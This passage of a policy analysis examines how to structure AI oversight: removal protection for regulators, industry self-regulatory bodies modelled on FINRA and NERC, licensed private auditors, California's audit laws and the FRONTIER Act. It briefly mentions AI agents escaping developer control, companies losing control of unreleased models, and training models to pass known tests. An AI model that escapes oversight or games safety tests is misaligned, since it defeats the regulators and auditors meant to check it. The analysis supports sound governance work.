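Procedural rules would help more against erratic action. A statute could require the regulator to publish its reasons and test results before it imposed or lifted a halt, or shortly afterward in an emergency. Anthropic had no published order to challenge in June 2026. With a published record, a developer or a safety group could ask a court to check whether the regulator had followed the law.

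A regulator can still have its own income, because in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But the bureau has to request that money, and in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that it would not take its next instalment. A compulsory fee on developers would avoid the need for a request, though a hostile director could still leave the money unspent.

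Congress might also try to protect the scientists who run the tests rather than the agency's leaders. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* explains that the rulings do not directly address civil servants or lower-ranking officers, but make it easier to argue that the president may remove them too. Private boards might also avoid the rulings, but they have their own legal problems.

It could be risky to add removal protection in the hope that a later Court will accept it. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to argue that unconstitutional removal protection undermines an agency's whole founding statute. An AI law could reduce this risk by stating that if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force.

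### Britain, the European Union and American states

The June rulings interpret the American Constitution, so they don't restrict other countries. In Britain, Parliament could pass a law protecting an AI regulator's leaders, and a later Parliament could repeal it by a simple majority. The Bank of England has set interest rates independently since 1997. The government chooses the inflation target and the Bank decides how to meet it. If inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must write an open letter explaining why.

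Britain's AI Security Institute has no comparable protection, because it is part of a government department. Even separate regulators can be vulnerable. In January 2025 ministers pushed out the chair of the competition authority, which they thought was doing too little for economic growth, and replaced him with a former head of Amazon's British business.

The European Central Bank is harder to control than the Federal Reserve or the Bank of England, because every member state would have to agree to change the treaty that protects its independence. Enforcement of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models is less protected. The European Commission handles it through the AI Office, one of its own departments. National governments are not allowed to instruct the Commission, but the Commission also negotiates trade and promotes European industry, so it has its own reasons to be lenient with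 a developer.

European law has protected other regulators better. It requires national data protection authorities to be completely independent, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken this rule by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. An AI authority with the same status could go to court in a dispute with its government.

American states can also protect their regulators, as far as their own constitutions allow. California's constitution gives the members of its Public Utilities Commission staggered six-year terms. The legislature can remove them only for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, and only by a two-thirds vote of each house. An AI commission on this model would be well insulated from the governor, but Congress could still preempt its rules with federal law. New York instead put the office that oversees its RAISE Act inside the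 Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints.

### Where the comparison with central banks fails

Everyone can see when the Federal Reserve misses its inflation target, and private economists can check the official figures against shop prices. AI safety has no such agreed measure. Reported incidents increase when developers report more honestly, and a test score shows only how a model behaved in the test.

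Setting a limit on catastrophic risk would not solve this. If the regulator's target were a yearly risk of no more than 0.1 per cent and the true risk were 1 per cent, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99 per cent if the regulator had met its target. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence of whether it was doing its job. The performance contracts that economists designed for central bankers would not work either, because nobody would know when to impose the penalty.

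Even a good measure depends on the people who produce it. In August 2025, after a weak jobs report, Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes US employment and consumer price figures. Outsiders would find an AI regulator's test results much harder to check than the price of food.

Central banks also supervise commercial banks, which is closer to AI regulation than setting interest rates is. A bank supervisor has to inspect complicated private firms, judge how likely they are to fail and intervene while they are still making money. Independence has not reliably made supervisors act in time. No president stopped the Federal Reserve from acting on Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review found that its supervisors had not recognised how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find.

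Insulation would also protect an AI regulator that was wrong or too close to the industry. Most people able to judge a frontier model work for a developer, used to work for one or may want to later. If such a person joined a regulator in 2027 on a 14-year term and approved every model, the next government would have to prove misconduct to replace them before 2041. Under the standard in Cook's case, wanting somebody stricter would not be cause for removal.

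A central bank that sets interest rates too low can raise them at its next meeting, and the damage is usually repairable. An AI regulator that wrongly halts a model can lift the halt later, but if it lets a developer publish a dangerous model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. This is a reason to protect halts more strongly than approvals. A country without the American restriction could give regulators terms of four or five years, let an independent review panel remove them for poor judgement, and bar ministers from dismissing anyone for halting a model. Ministers could still give a false reason for a dismissal, so a court would have to be willing to examine the stated reason.

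An agency stays independent only as long as politicians tolerate it. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank of the United States' charter in 1832, partly because he could not control the bank, and then easily won re-election. Congress created the next central bank about 80 years later, after a series of financial panics had persuaded enough people that the country needed one. An AI regulator that halted a popular product before the public had seen a serious accident might have as few defenders as the Second Bank did.

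## Could an industry body write and enforce the rules?

The president can now dismiss the heads of most agencies that might regulate AI, but not the board of a private organisation. Partly for this reason, several proposals from 2026 would assign AI regulation to a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government supervisor. Most are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

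### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit organisation that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public has to join, and the members' fees pay for the staff. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

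FINRA (2026) says it accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts their use, which should reduce any temptation to fine members to pay salaries.

The SEC generally has to approve a FINRA rule before it takes effect, and can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. Approval can be slow. FINRA proposed a new rule on brokers' outside investment work in January 2026, and the SEC approved it on 15 September, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Approves FINRA's New "Outside Activities" Rule* (2026). A frontier developer can replace its best model in eight months, so an AI body would need a faster way to update its tests.

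The SEC originally had less control. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, writes that Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a shotgun "behind the door", and hoped never to use it. Self-regulation missed too much misconduct, and in 1975 Congress let the SEC review more rules and penalties and write more requirements of its own.

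The SEC is still taking over work from private bodies. In November 2026 it proposed to run the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades that the exchanges and FINRA now operate jointly. The National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC blames the system's difficulties on its 29 private owners, and that operating costs had reached nearly $250 million a year. The SEC would pay its own costs with money from Congress, so the system would come to depend on yearly appropriations.

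### How the electricity industry does it

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards to prevent blackouts. These standards were still voluntary in August 2003, when a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of them. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards, overseen by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

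FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself. Such an order can produce a standard quickly. In March 2014, after gunmen damaged a substation in California, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard on physical security. NERC delivered it in May, and FERC approved it in November.

Without that pressure, NERC has sometimes been slow. After cold weather shut down power plants in Texas in February 2011, it issued voluntary guidance on preparing for winter. Its compulsory cold-weather standards took effect only in 2023, two years after a winter storm that left millions of Texans without power and killed more than 200 people.

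### The proposals of 2026

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea and called the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. At first, each developer would publish its own safety framework, and professional auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. The developer could correct problems before the auditors finished their report and sent it to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common standards would come later.

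Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own version in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes that developers voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body would update its tests about every three months and eventually keep some of them secret, so that developers couldn't train models to pass them. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the plan.

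Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal, with the SEC as supervisor. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and Trump had not yet seen it. According to the report, which Claims Journal republished, it was unclear who would fund the body or what tests it would run. Fortune (2026) describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them. But FERC also supervises such a body, NERC, and Congress could give another agency the same role for AI.

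Neither the Treasury nor the White House appears to have announced a decision on the plan by early December. In the meantime, the administration has chosen a voluntary accord and a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its head, Jay Clayton, knows FINRA well from chairing the SEC from 2017 to 2020. The Indian Express' *Who is Jay Clayton* reports that the force has 120 days to recommend what the government's responsibilities should be, which would put its report in early 2027. Clayton's public remarks have mostly been about competition with China. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026).

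Congress seems to be moving towards a government regulator instead. Three plans from the autumn would all rely on a federal agency:

- Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, as described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write the standards, with an independent audit before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026).
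- Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the danger would have to be foreseeable and close at hand, and large enough to cost over $1 billion or to leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already disagreed with Hassabis in July. He wanted a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

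### Thomas's design

Thomas gives the most detailed account of how an AI body might work. It borrows from both FINRA and NERC.

| | FINRA | NERC | Proposed AI body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | SEC | FERC | A new agency in the Commerce Department, built from part of CAISI |
| Members | Brokerage firms | Companies that own, run or use the main power grid | Developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations |
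| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry, and the chief executive | Independent trustees and the chief executive | Two or three more independent governors than industry ones |
| Source of money | Members' fees | A charge that reaches electricity users | A charge on computing that reaches its users |
| If the body fails to write a rule | The SEC can write it | FERC can only order the body to propose one | The supervisor can write it after a deadline |

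The supervisor, not the industry body, would update the computing threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. If the industry body did this, its existing members would be tempted to set the cutoff to suit themselves, for instance by making a small competitor pay for tests it could barely afford. The supervisor could also name individual companies that had arranged their business to stay below the threshold.

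Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them or sit on the board. Cloud companies and other businesses could not offer a foreign model in the United States unless it met the same standards. A determined person could still download a model that didn't meet them, but Thomas thinks businesses account for most use and much of the risk.

Independent governors could not have important business ties to any member. A candidate would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors to join the board. The supervisor could veto the choice. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

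Requiring both groups to approve governors should produce governors whom the companies respect, but it also lets the companies weaken the independent majority. Suppose a board has seven independent governors and five from industry, and any three of the industry governors can block a nominee. If three independent governors' terms ended and the industry governors rejected every successor, industry would have a majority of five to four. A rule that governors stay in office until someone replaces them would prevent this.

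An industry body has little reason to keep writing rules once it has met its basic legal duties, so the supervisor could ask for a rule on a stated subject by a set date, and impose its own if the body did not respond adequately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor's rule would cost the members $10 million a year and their own rule would cost $4 million, while having no rule would cost nothing. If they think the supervisor will act with probability *p*, ignoring the request costs them an average of *p* × $10 million a year, so writing the rule is cheaper only if *p* is above 40 per cent.

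Under an administration that opposes regulation, *p* might be close to zero, and the members could safely wait. Congress could make the threat more credible with a hammer provision, a strict rule in the statute that takes effect if neither the body nor the supervisor has acted.

A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the charge on to their customers. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum percentage, so that nobody could underfund the body or let its budget grow without limit. If customers spent $300 billion a year on computing, a charge of 0.1 per cent would raise $300 million. That could pay for 150 engineers at $1 million each and leave $150 million for tests. A developer that bought a tenth of the computing would provide only $30 million, and could not withhold it in protest.

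The staff would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. The audits would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. A developer that disputed a finding would first try to settle the dispute, and could then appeal to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. The supervisor could also act against developers directly, and could punish the body for failing to enforce its own rules.

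### Is a private board more independent than an agency?

Thomas argues that formal independence is no longer a reason to prefer one agency over another, because the president controls them all. Independence has to come from the private board. A president who disliked the board's decisions could replace the leaders of the agency that supervises it, but not the board's governors.

This protects existing rules better than new ones. A hostile supervisor trying to weaken an existing rule would have to stay within the statute's limits on subject matter, give reasons and defend them in court, but it could block a new rule by withholding approval. It could also veto every new governor or reject the body's budget, although the minimum charge would limit the damage from a rejected budget.

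Whether the president can remove the governors also depends on whether courts accept that the body really is private. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors and is one of the models Google lists for such a body, is legally a non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down its members' strong protection from removal, and in 2021 the SEC dismissed its chair.

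In a 1995 case about the railway company Amtrak, the Court counted a corporation as part of the government because Congress had created it by a special law for public purposes and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A board of governors that elected its own successors would probably not count as part of the government under this test. The first board is a harder case because somebody has to choose it before any governors exist. Thomas suggests that the statute could name the first independent governors, or that a committee including the supervisor and political representatives could pick them. Either method would let opponents argue that the governors are public officials whom the president may dismiss.

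### Why the government must still approve the rules

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give a private group unsupervised power to make binding rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of miners, set wages and hours for the whole industry. Four years later it upheld a new coal law under which producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

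Courts still disagree about how much control the government must keep over a private rule-maker. In 2020, Congress created a private authority to regulate horse racing, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the commission could reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them, and within weeks Congress gave the commission that power. Appeals courts then disagreed about whether the authority could enforce its own rules, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to them. An AI body modeled on NERC would be vulnerable under the 2022 decision's reasoning, since FERC can't rewrite NERC's standards either.

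The power to punish members raises the same problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court found in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. If courts applied the same rule to an AI industry body, it might be unable to shut a developer out of the market until a federal agency had reviewed its decision, and the developer could keep selling a dangerous model in the meantime.

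The doctrine therefore makes an inactive supervisor more damaging, because no rule binds anyone until the supervisor approves it. Securities law partly addresses this problem by treating a proposed rule as approved if the SEC misses its final deadline for deciding on it. An AI statute could do the same, though a judge who wanted real supervision might not accept silence as approval.

Frazier thinks the arrangement is unstable because a loosely supervised private body uses public power without answering to the public, while a tightly supervised one faces the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. He would create several smaller bodies, each under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. These bodies would develop tests and carry out audits, but a federal agency would have to impose any penalty or halt itself,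 or review it promptly before it took effect.

Splitting the work would make each body easier to defend in court. But a frontier model can help with both hacking and biology, so its developer might have to satisfy several bodies at once. And no existing agency is clearly responsible for an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. Frazier would have CAISI set common minimum standards. That would help, but it would also create much of the single federal regulator he wants to avoid.

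### Capture by the companies

An industry body may come to serve its largest members instead of the public. In 1996, for example, the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and was too heavily influenced by the dealers who traded there. To settle the case, the predecessor agreed to strong public representation on its board.

In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to reverse this rule and let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that the SEC, its professional staff and an audit committee with a public majority would still protect the public. The SEC had not decided by late November. If it agrees, it will have given up the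 independent majority that Thomas borrows from FINRA after about 30 years. An AI statute could require the majority, so that only Congress could change it.

Capture may be easier in AI because the industry has so few companies. FINRA has more than 3,000 members with different interests, whereas perhaps five or six developers would dominate an AI body. Thomas replies that these developers are fierce rivals, and that one of them will always gain from strict enforcement of a rule that burdens its competitors more. This rivalry should help when a rule affects developers differently, but much less when it would slow all of them down.

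Industry funding creates a further conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares it to the conflict at credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The Council's experts would let the industry pay for testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe. A charge on computing power is a partial remedy, since developers would not negotiate their own fees. But Google sells computing power and also builds frontier models, so it would be both a seller and a user of the computing being charged for.

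The companies can also influence which harms the body considers. Tech Policy Press complains that Google's plan helps to define what counts as an AI problem, as well as recommending rules. A FARO would concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, and Google would leave most other harms to existing law. That focus is reasonable for a body meant to prevent catastrophes, but a company with other products to protect has its own reasons to favour it.

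### Voluntary membership and the September letter

A simpler weakness of Hassabis's first stage is that testing is voluntary. A developer worried about its results can decline to submit a model, and one that submits accepts a delay of up to 30 days that a competitor can avoid. The Council's experts point out that outside testers already work on these terms, with companies deciding what access to give for each release under confidentiality agreements. Hassabis says that compulsory testing could "quickly follow", but that step would almost certainly need Congress. NERC's standards remained voluntary for decades, until a disaster led Congress to make them mandatory.

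Some safety groups oppose letting companies write the rules. Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to urge a law that empowers "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (letter published by ARI, 2026). They also want independent audits to be compulsory and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. They cite the summer's AI incidents and say that companies have not been open about losing control of unreleased models.

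In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) takes the softer position that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

The letter's objection is strong against Google's first stage, in which auditors would check a developer's conduct against a framework the developer wrote. It is weaker against Thomas's design, which makes membership compulsory, gives independent governors the majority and requires a public agency to approve every rule. The signatories could still object that company staff would help draft the rules. But if the law left standards to an agency, the administration in office would have to write them, and the present one doesn't want to. A private body would at least have drafts ready when a supervisor was willing to approve them.

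### What the body could do before a statute exists

Developers could set up an industry body now, hire staff, agree on tests and publish the results. But agreeing to delay their releases might break antitrust law, so Hassabis's coordinated slowdown would need an exemption.

Thomas thinks the president could provide antitrust protection through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government organise industry for national defence. Companies that take part in an approved voluntary agreement under the Act have a defence against antitrust claims. The president has to find that there is a threat to national defence, and the attorney general has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

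The new body could then write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval, and the government could buy AI models only from developers that followed them. A developer that refused would lose federal contracts but could still sell to everyone else. Thomas expects companies to join partly because the first members would shape rules that Congress might later make compulsory. That is a real incentive, but it could also let the largest developers write much of the rulebook before any independent governor had a vote.

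## Can licensed private auditors stand in for government inspectors?

One proposal is for each AI developer to hire an outside firm, licensed by the government, to inspect it. Officials would have to judge whether a few firms were competent and honest, but would not have to test every AI model themselves.

### A market in regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first proposed having licensed private auditors stand in for government inspectors in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their fuller account, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), begins with two weaknesses of existing approaches. Legislatures can't turn broad goals into technical tests quickly enough, so they usually leave the details to standards bodies outside government. But many of those details are value judgments, such as how much risk to accept for a useful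 product, and voters can't hold an industry body to account for them.

Their scheme works in four steps:

1. The government sets the outcome. It could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private firms apply for a licence to regulate by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. The government audits them afterwards.
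3. Each company in the regulated industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but may choose which one.
4. The private regulators compete for clients, which gives them a reason to invent better methods. A firm that regulates banks might build software that samples their transactions automatically.

Hadfield and Clark would leave the government to decide what the rules should achieve, whereas under self-regulation companies help make that decision. They also expect private regulators to hold licences in several countries, which could spare developers some duplicate inspections.

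Competition between private regulators should work well if the government can measure the outcome. Banks handle so many payments that officials could soon see which regulator let more fraud through. AI catastrophes are too rare for officials to compare regulators this way. If officials cannot tell a careful regulator from a careless one, developers have a reason to choose the cheapest or the least demanding. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach will not suit every problem, and they rely on government rules to keep the private regulators honest.

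### Protection from lawsuits in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar but voluntary scheme. A developer could ask a government-authorised private body to certify that it met a heightened standard of care. Certification would give the developer legal protection, known as a safe harbour, from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, for example, the victims could still sue the criminal but would have little or no claim against the developer.

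Ball wants the government to authorise several certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. They would certify whole companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and some model-based legal thresholds failed to cover the first reasoning models. A certifier could then examine a developer's internal procedures and unreleased models. It could also pass safety research between developers, who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

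The protection would not apply to consumer protection or civil rights law, so states could still sue under those statutes. It also would not cover accidents the developer itself causes, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

### When a safe harbour makes the public safer

The effect of such a bargain depends on how much liability the developer would face without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer does whatever costs it least, and that misuse of its model would cause $200 million of harm a year. The precautions that certifiers require cost $50 million a year and reduce the harm to $80 million. A newer measure, which certifiers do not yet require, works only alongside those precautions. It costs another $10 million and reduces the harm to $40 million.

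| Share of the harm that courts make the developer pay | Yearly harm with no safe harbour | Yearly harm if the law offers one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | $200 million, because $40 million in damages costs less than the precautions | $200 million, because certification costs more than the damages |
| 30 per cent | $200 million, because $60 million in damages still costs less than taking precautions and paying for the remaining harm | $80 million, because certification costs only $50 million |
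| 100 per cent | $40 million, because the developer saves money by taking every precaution | $80 million, because the newer measure no longer saves the developer anything |

The safe harbour cuts the harm by more than half when liability is moderate, but doubles it when liability is full. If liability is very weak, no developer opts in. Nobody yet knows how much American courts will make developers pay for misuse, so a safe harbour might attract companies that fear large damages. If legislatures adopted the strict liability that Weil proposes, a safe harbour would weaken developers' reason to look for precautions that nobody yet requires.

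The Institute for Law & AI has warned about safe harbours. These could also weaken insurance, because an insurer that expects no claims against a certified developer has little reason to ask for newer safety measures.

Ball's scheme could avoid some of this loss if certifiers quickly added new measures to their standards. Certifiers can also require a precaution before an accident, rather than leaving a jury to criticise its absence afterwards. One compromise, close to what California has chosen, is to let courts treat certification as evidence of reasonable care without letting it decide the case.

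### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, which deal with auditors of AI systems. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the source of S.B. 813. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper.

S.B. 813 creates a voluntary credential. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028. Applicants must describe their methods, and the agency will consider whether they have enough technical expertise and can manage conflicts of interest. The organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the organisations must stay free of the companies' control. The agency must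 also write procedures for ending a designation, for instance after a misleading report or a lapse in security.

No company has to hire one of these organisations. If a company does and is later sued over harm from its AI system, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm, in a summary on Mondaq, calls the meaning of this phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also help the plaintiff if it listed faults that the developer then did not fix. A developer that expects a bad result may therefore prefer not to be audited.

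A.B. 1405 is compulsory for auditors but not for the companies they audit. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not audit a company if a financial or business interest would impair their objectivity, and they may not negotiate for a job with it during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. According to Mondaq, they also may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone to the audit who was responsible for the same matters at the company within the previous 12 months. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

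A covered audit under S.B. 813 examines only the controls a company needs to comply with state law. For a frontier developer, the main state law is S.B. 53, which requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. An audit may therefore show only that the developer followed its own rules. An earlier version of S.B. 813 also included audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis.

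On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. Mondaq reports that the order brought forward the criteria for verification organisations from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The register will open in 2027, though Mondaq's summary gives both 1 May and 1 December as the date, and auditors still do not have to register until 2029. Newsom asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on placing assessors inside frontier developers, having them verify the developers' safety frameworks, and creating a government-verified "kill switch". Making any of these compulsory would probably require another law.

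### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who had earlier announced the draft Great American AI Act, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. It would give larger developers more duties and, unlike the earlier draft, has no expiry date.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
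|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
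| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also retain a licensed independent verification organisation |

The heavier duties apply only to a company that meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but sold almost nothing would need neither an auditor nor a licensed assessor, even if it was running dangerous models internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend these duties to a small developer that turned out to be dangerous.

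The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. The licensed assessor would have the harder job of deciding whether the framework and the developer's precautions were good enough. The assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would also assess models that the developer used only internally.

At least every six months, the assessor would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not suppress a bad one. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it would do about any faults, and the assessor would then have seven days to state whether that plan was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. In California, by contrast, the auditor gives its report to the company that hired it.

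Fathom supports the bill as a way to build a competitive market of verifiers. The bill would also displace state rules on audits for catastrophic risk. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced and lists no later action as of 9 September. By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier developers. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

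### The company pays its inspector

California's laws and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose and pay its auditor. They forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but the auditor still has a conflict of interest because it will want to keep its client.

Suppose an assessor earns $20 million a year from each of two developers (the numbers here are invented). If a harsh report raises the chance that one of them leaves by 30 percentage points, it costs the assessor an average of $6 million in yearly fees. A lenient report might carry a 5 per cent chance of losing the assessor its licence, and therefore both clients, which costs an average of $2 million. The lenient report is more profitable as long as the chance of losing the licence is below 15 per cent.

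*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy for this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors systematically reported figures just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. For some of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

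An AI law could copy the experiment by having an official assign assessors and pay them from a fee on developers. Assessors would then not need to please developers to get work, but developers could no longer choose the best assessor, and Hadfield and Clark rely on that competition. Repeating an assessor's work would also be harder than repeating a pollution reading, because two competent experts might disagree about whether a developer's precautions were adequate. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier one, but would not require such checks.

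The bill would also remove one reason for assessors to be careful, because nobody could sue a licensed assessor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Some protection is probably necessary, since few firms would take on work that exposed them to claims many times larger than their assets. But a merely careless assessor would risk only its licence and reputation.

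### Too few people to do the work

Assessors would have to hire from the same small group of engineers as the developers, and Thomas estimates their pay at roughly $1 million a year. Rules on independence shrink the group further, because the people who know a developer's systems best have usually worked on them recently. The FRONTIER Act would let an assessor subcontract part of the work to specialists, which should help with subjects such as biological weapons. California would also accept universities and non-profit organisations as auditors.

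The federal bill would have GAO monitor for a shortage of licensed assessors by reporting to Congress every year on how many there were, whether they could meet demand and what kept others out of the market. If only one assessor were licensed, every very large developer would have to use it. The Under Secretary would then hesitate to revoke its licence even for poor work, because that would leave all those developers without an assessor.

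### Licensing, acceptable risk and a bad report

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could prevent the licensed assessments by not licensing anybody. Developers would have to retain an assessor starting a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client. The licensing rules would be due about six months after the bill became law, but without a first licence the duty would never begin. As with the yearly safety certificates, Congress could prevent this by accepting assessors licensed elsewhere. The yearly audit against the developer's own framework has a fixed starting date and does not need a licensed auditor, so it would be less affected if the Under Secretary did nothing.

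The government would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The bill sets a broad standard, requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 4 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $40 billion. It would pass if an assessor put its benefits at $100 billion, but fail if another put them at $20 billion. The developer could pick the more optimistic assessor, and a private firm would in effect have decided that a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe was acceptable. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make that kind of decision. The Under Secretary could limit the problem, but only by choosing to set strict minimum requirements for assessments and reject applicants with weak methods.

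An assessor's bad report would not by itself stop a model. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for offences such as refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but it does not list ignoring the assessor's advice as an offence. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model, but would not have to. The first suspension could last up to 45 days, and later ones could run for renewable periods of 90 days. A developer that defied the order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately broke it could go to prison.

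These orders have better protections against erratic action than the letter Anthropic received in June. The Secretary would have to give reasons, publish each final order and offer the developer a quick hearing. But the bill would make such orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary did nothing, nobody else in the executive branch could restrict the model on that ground.

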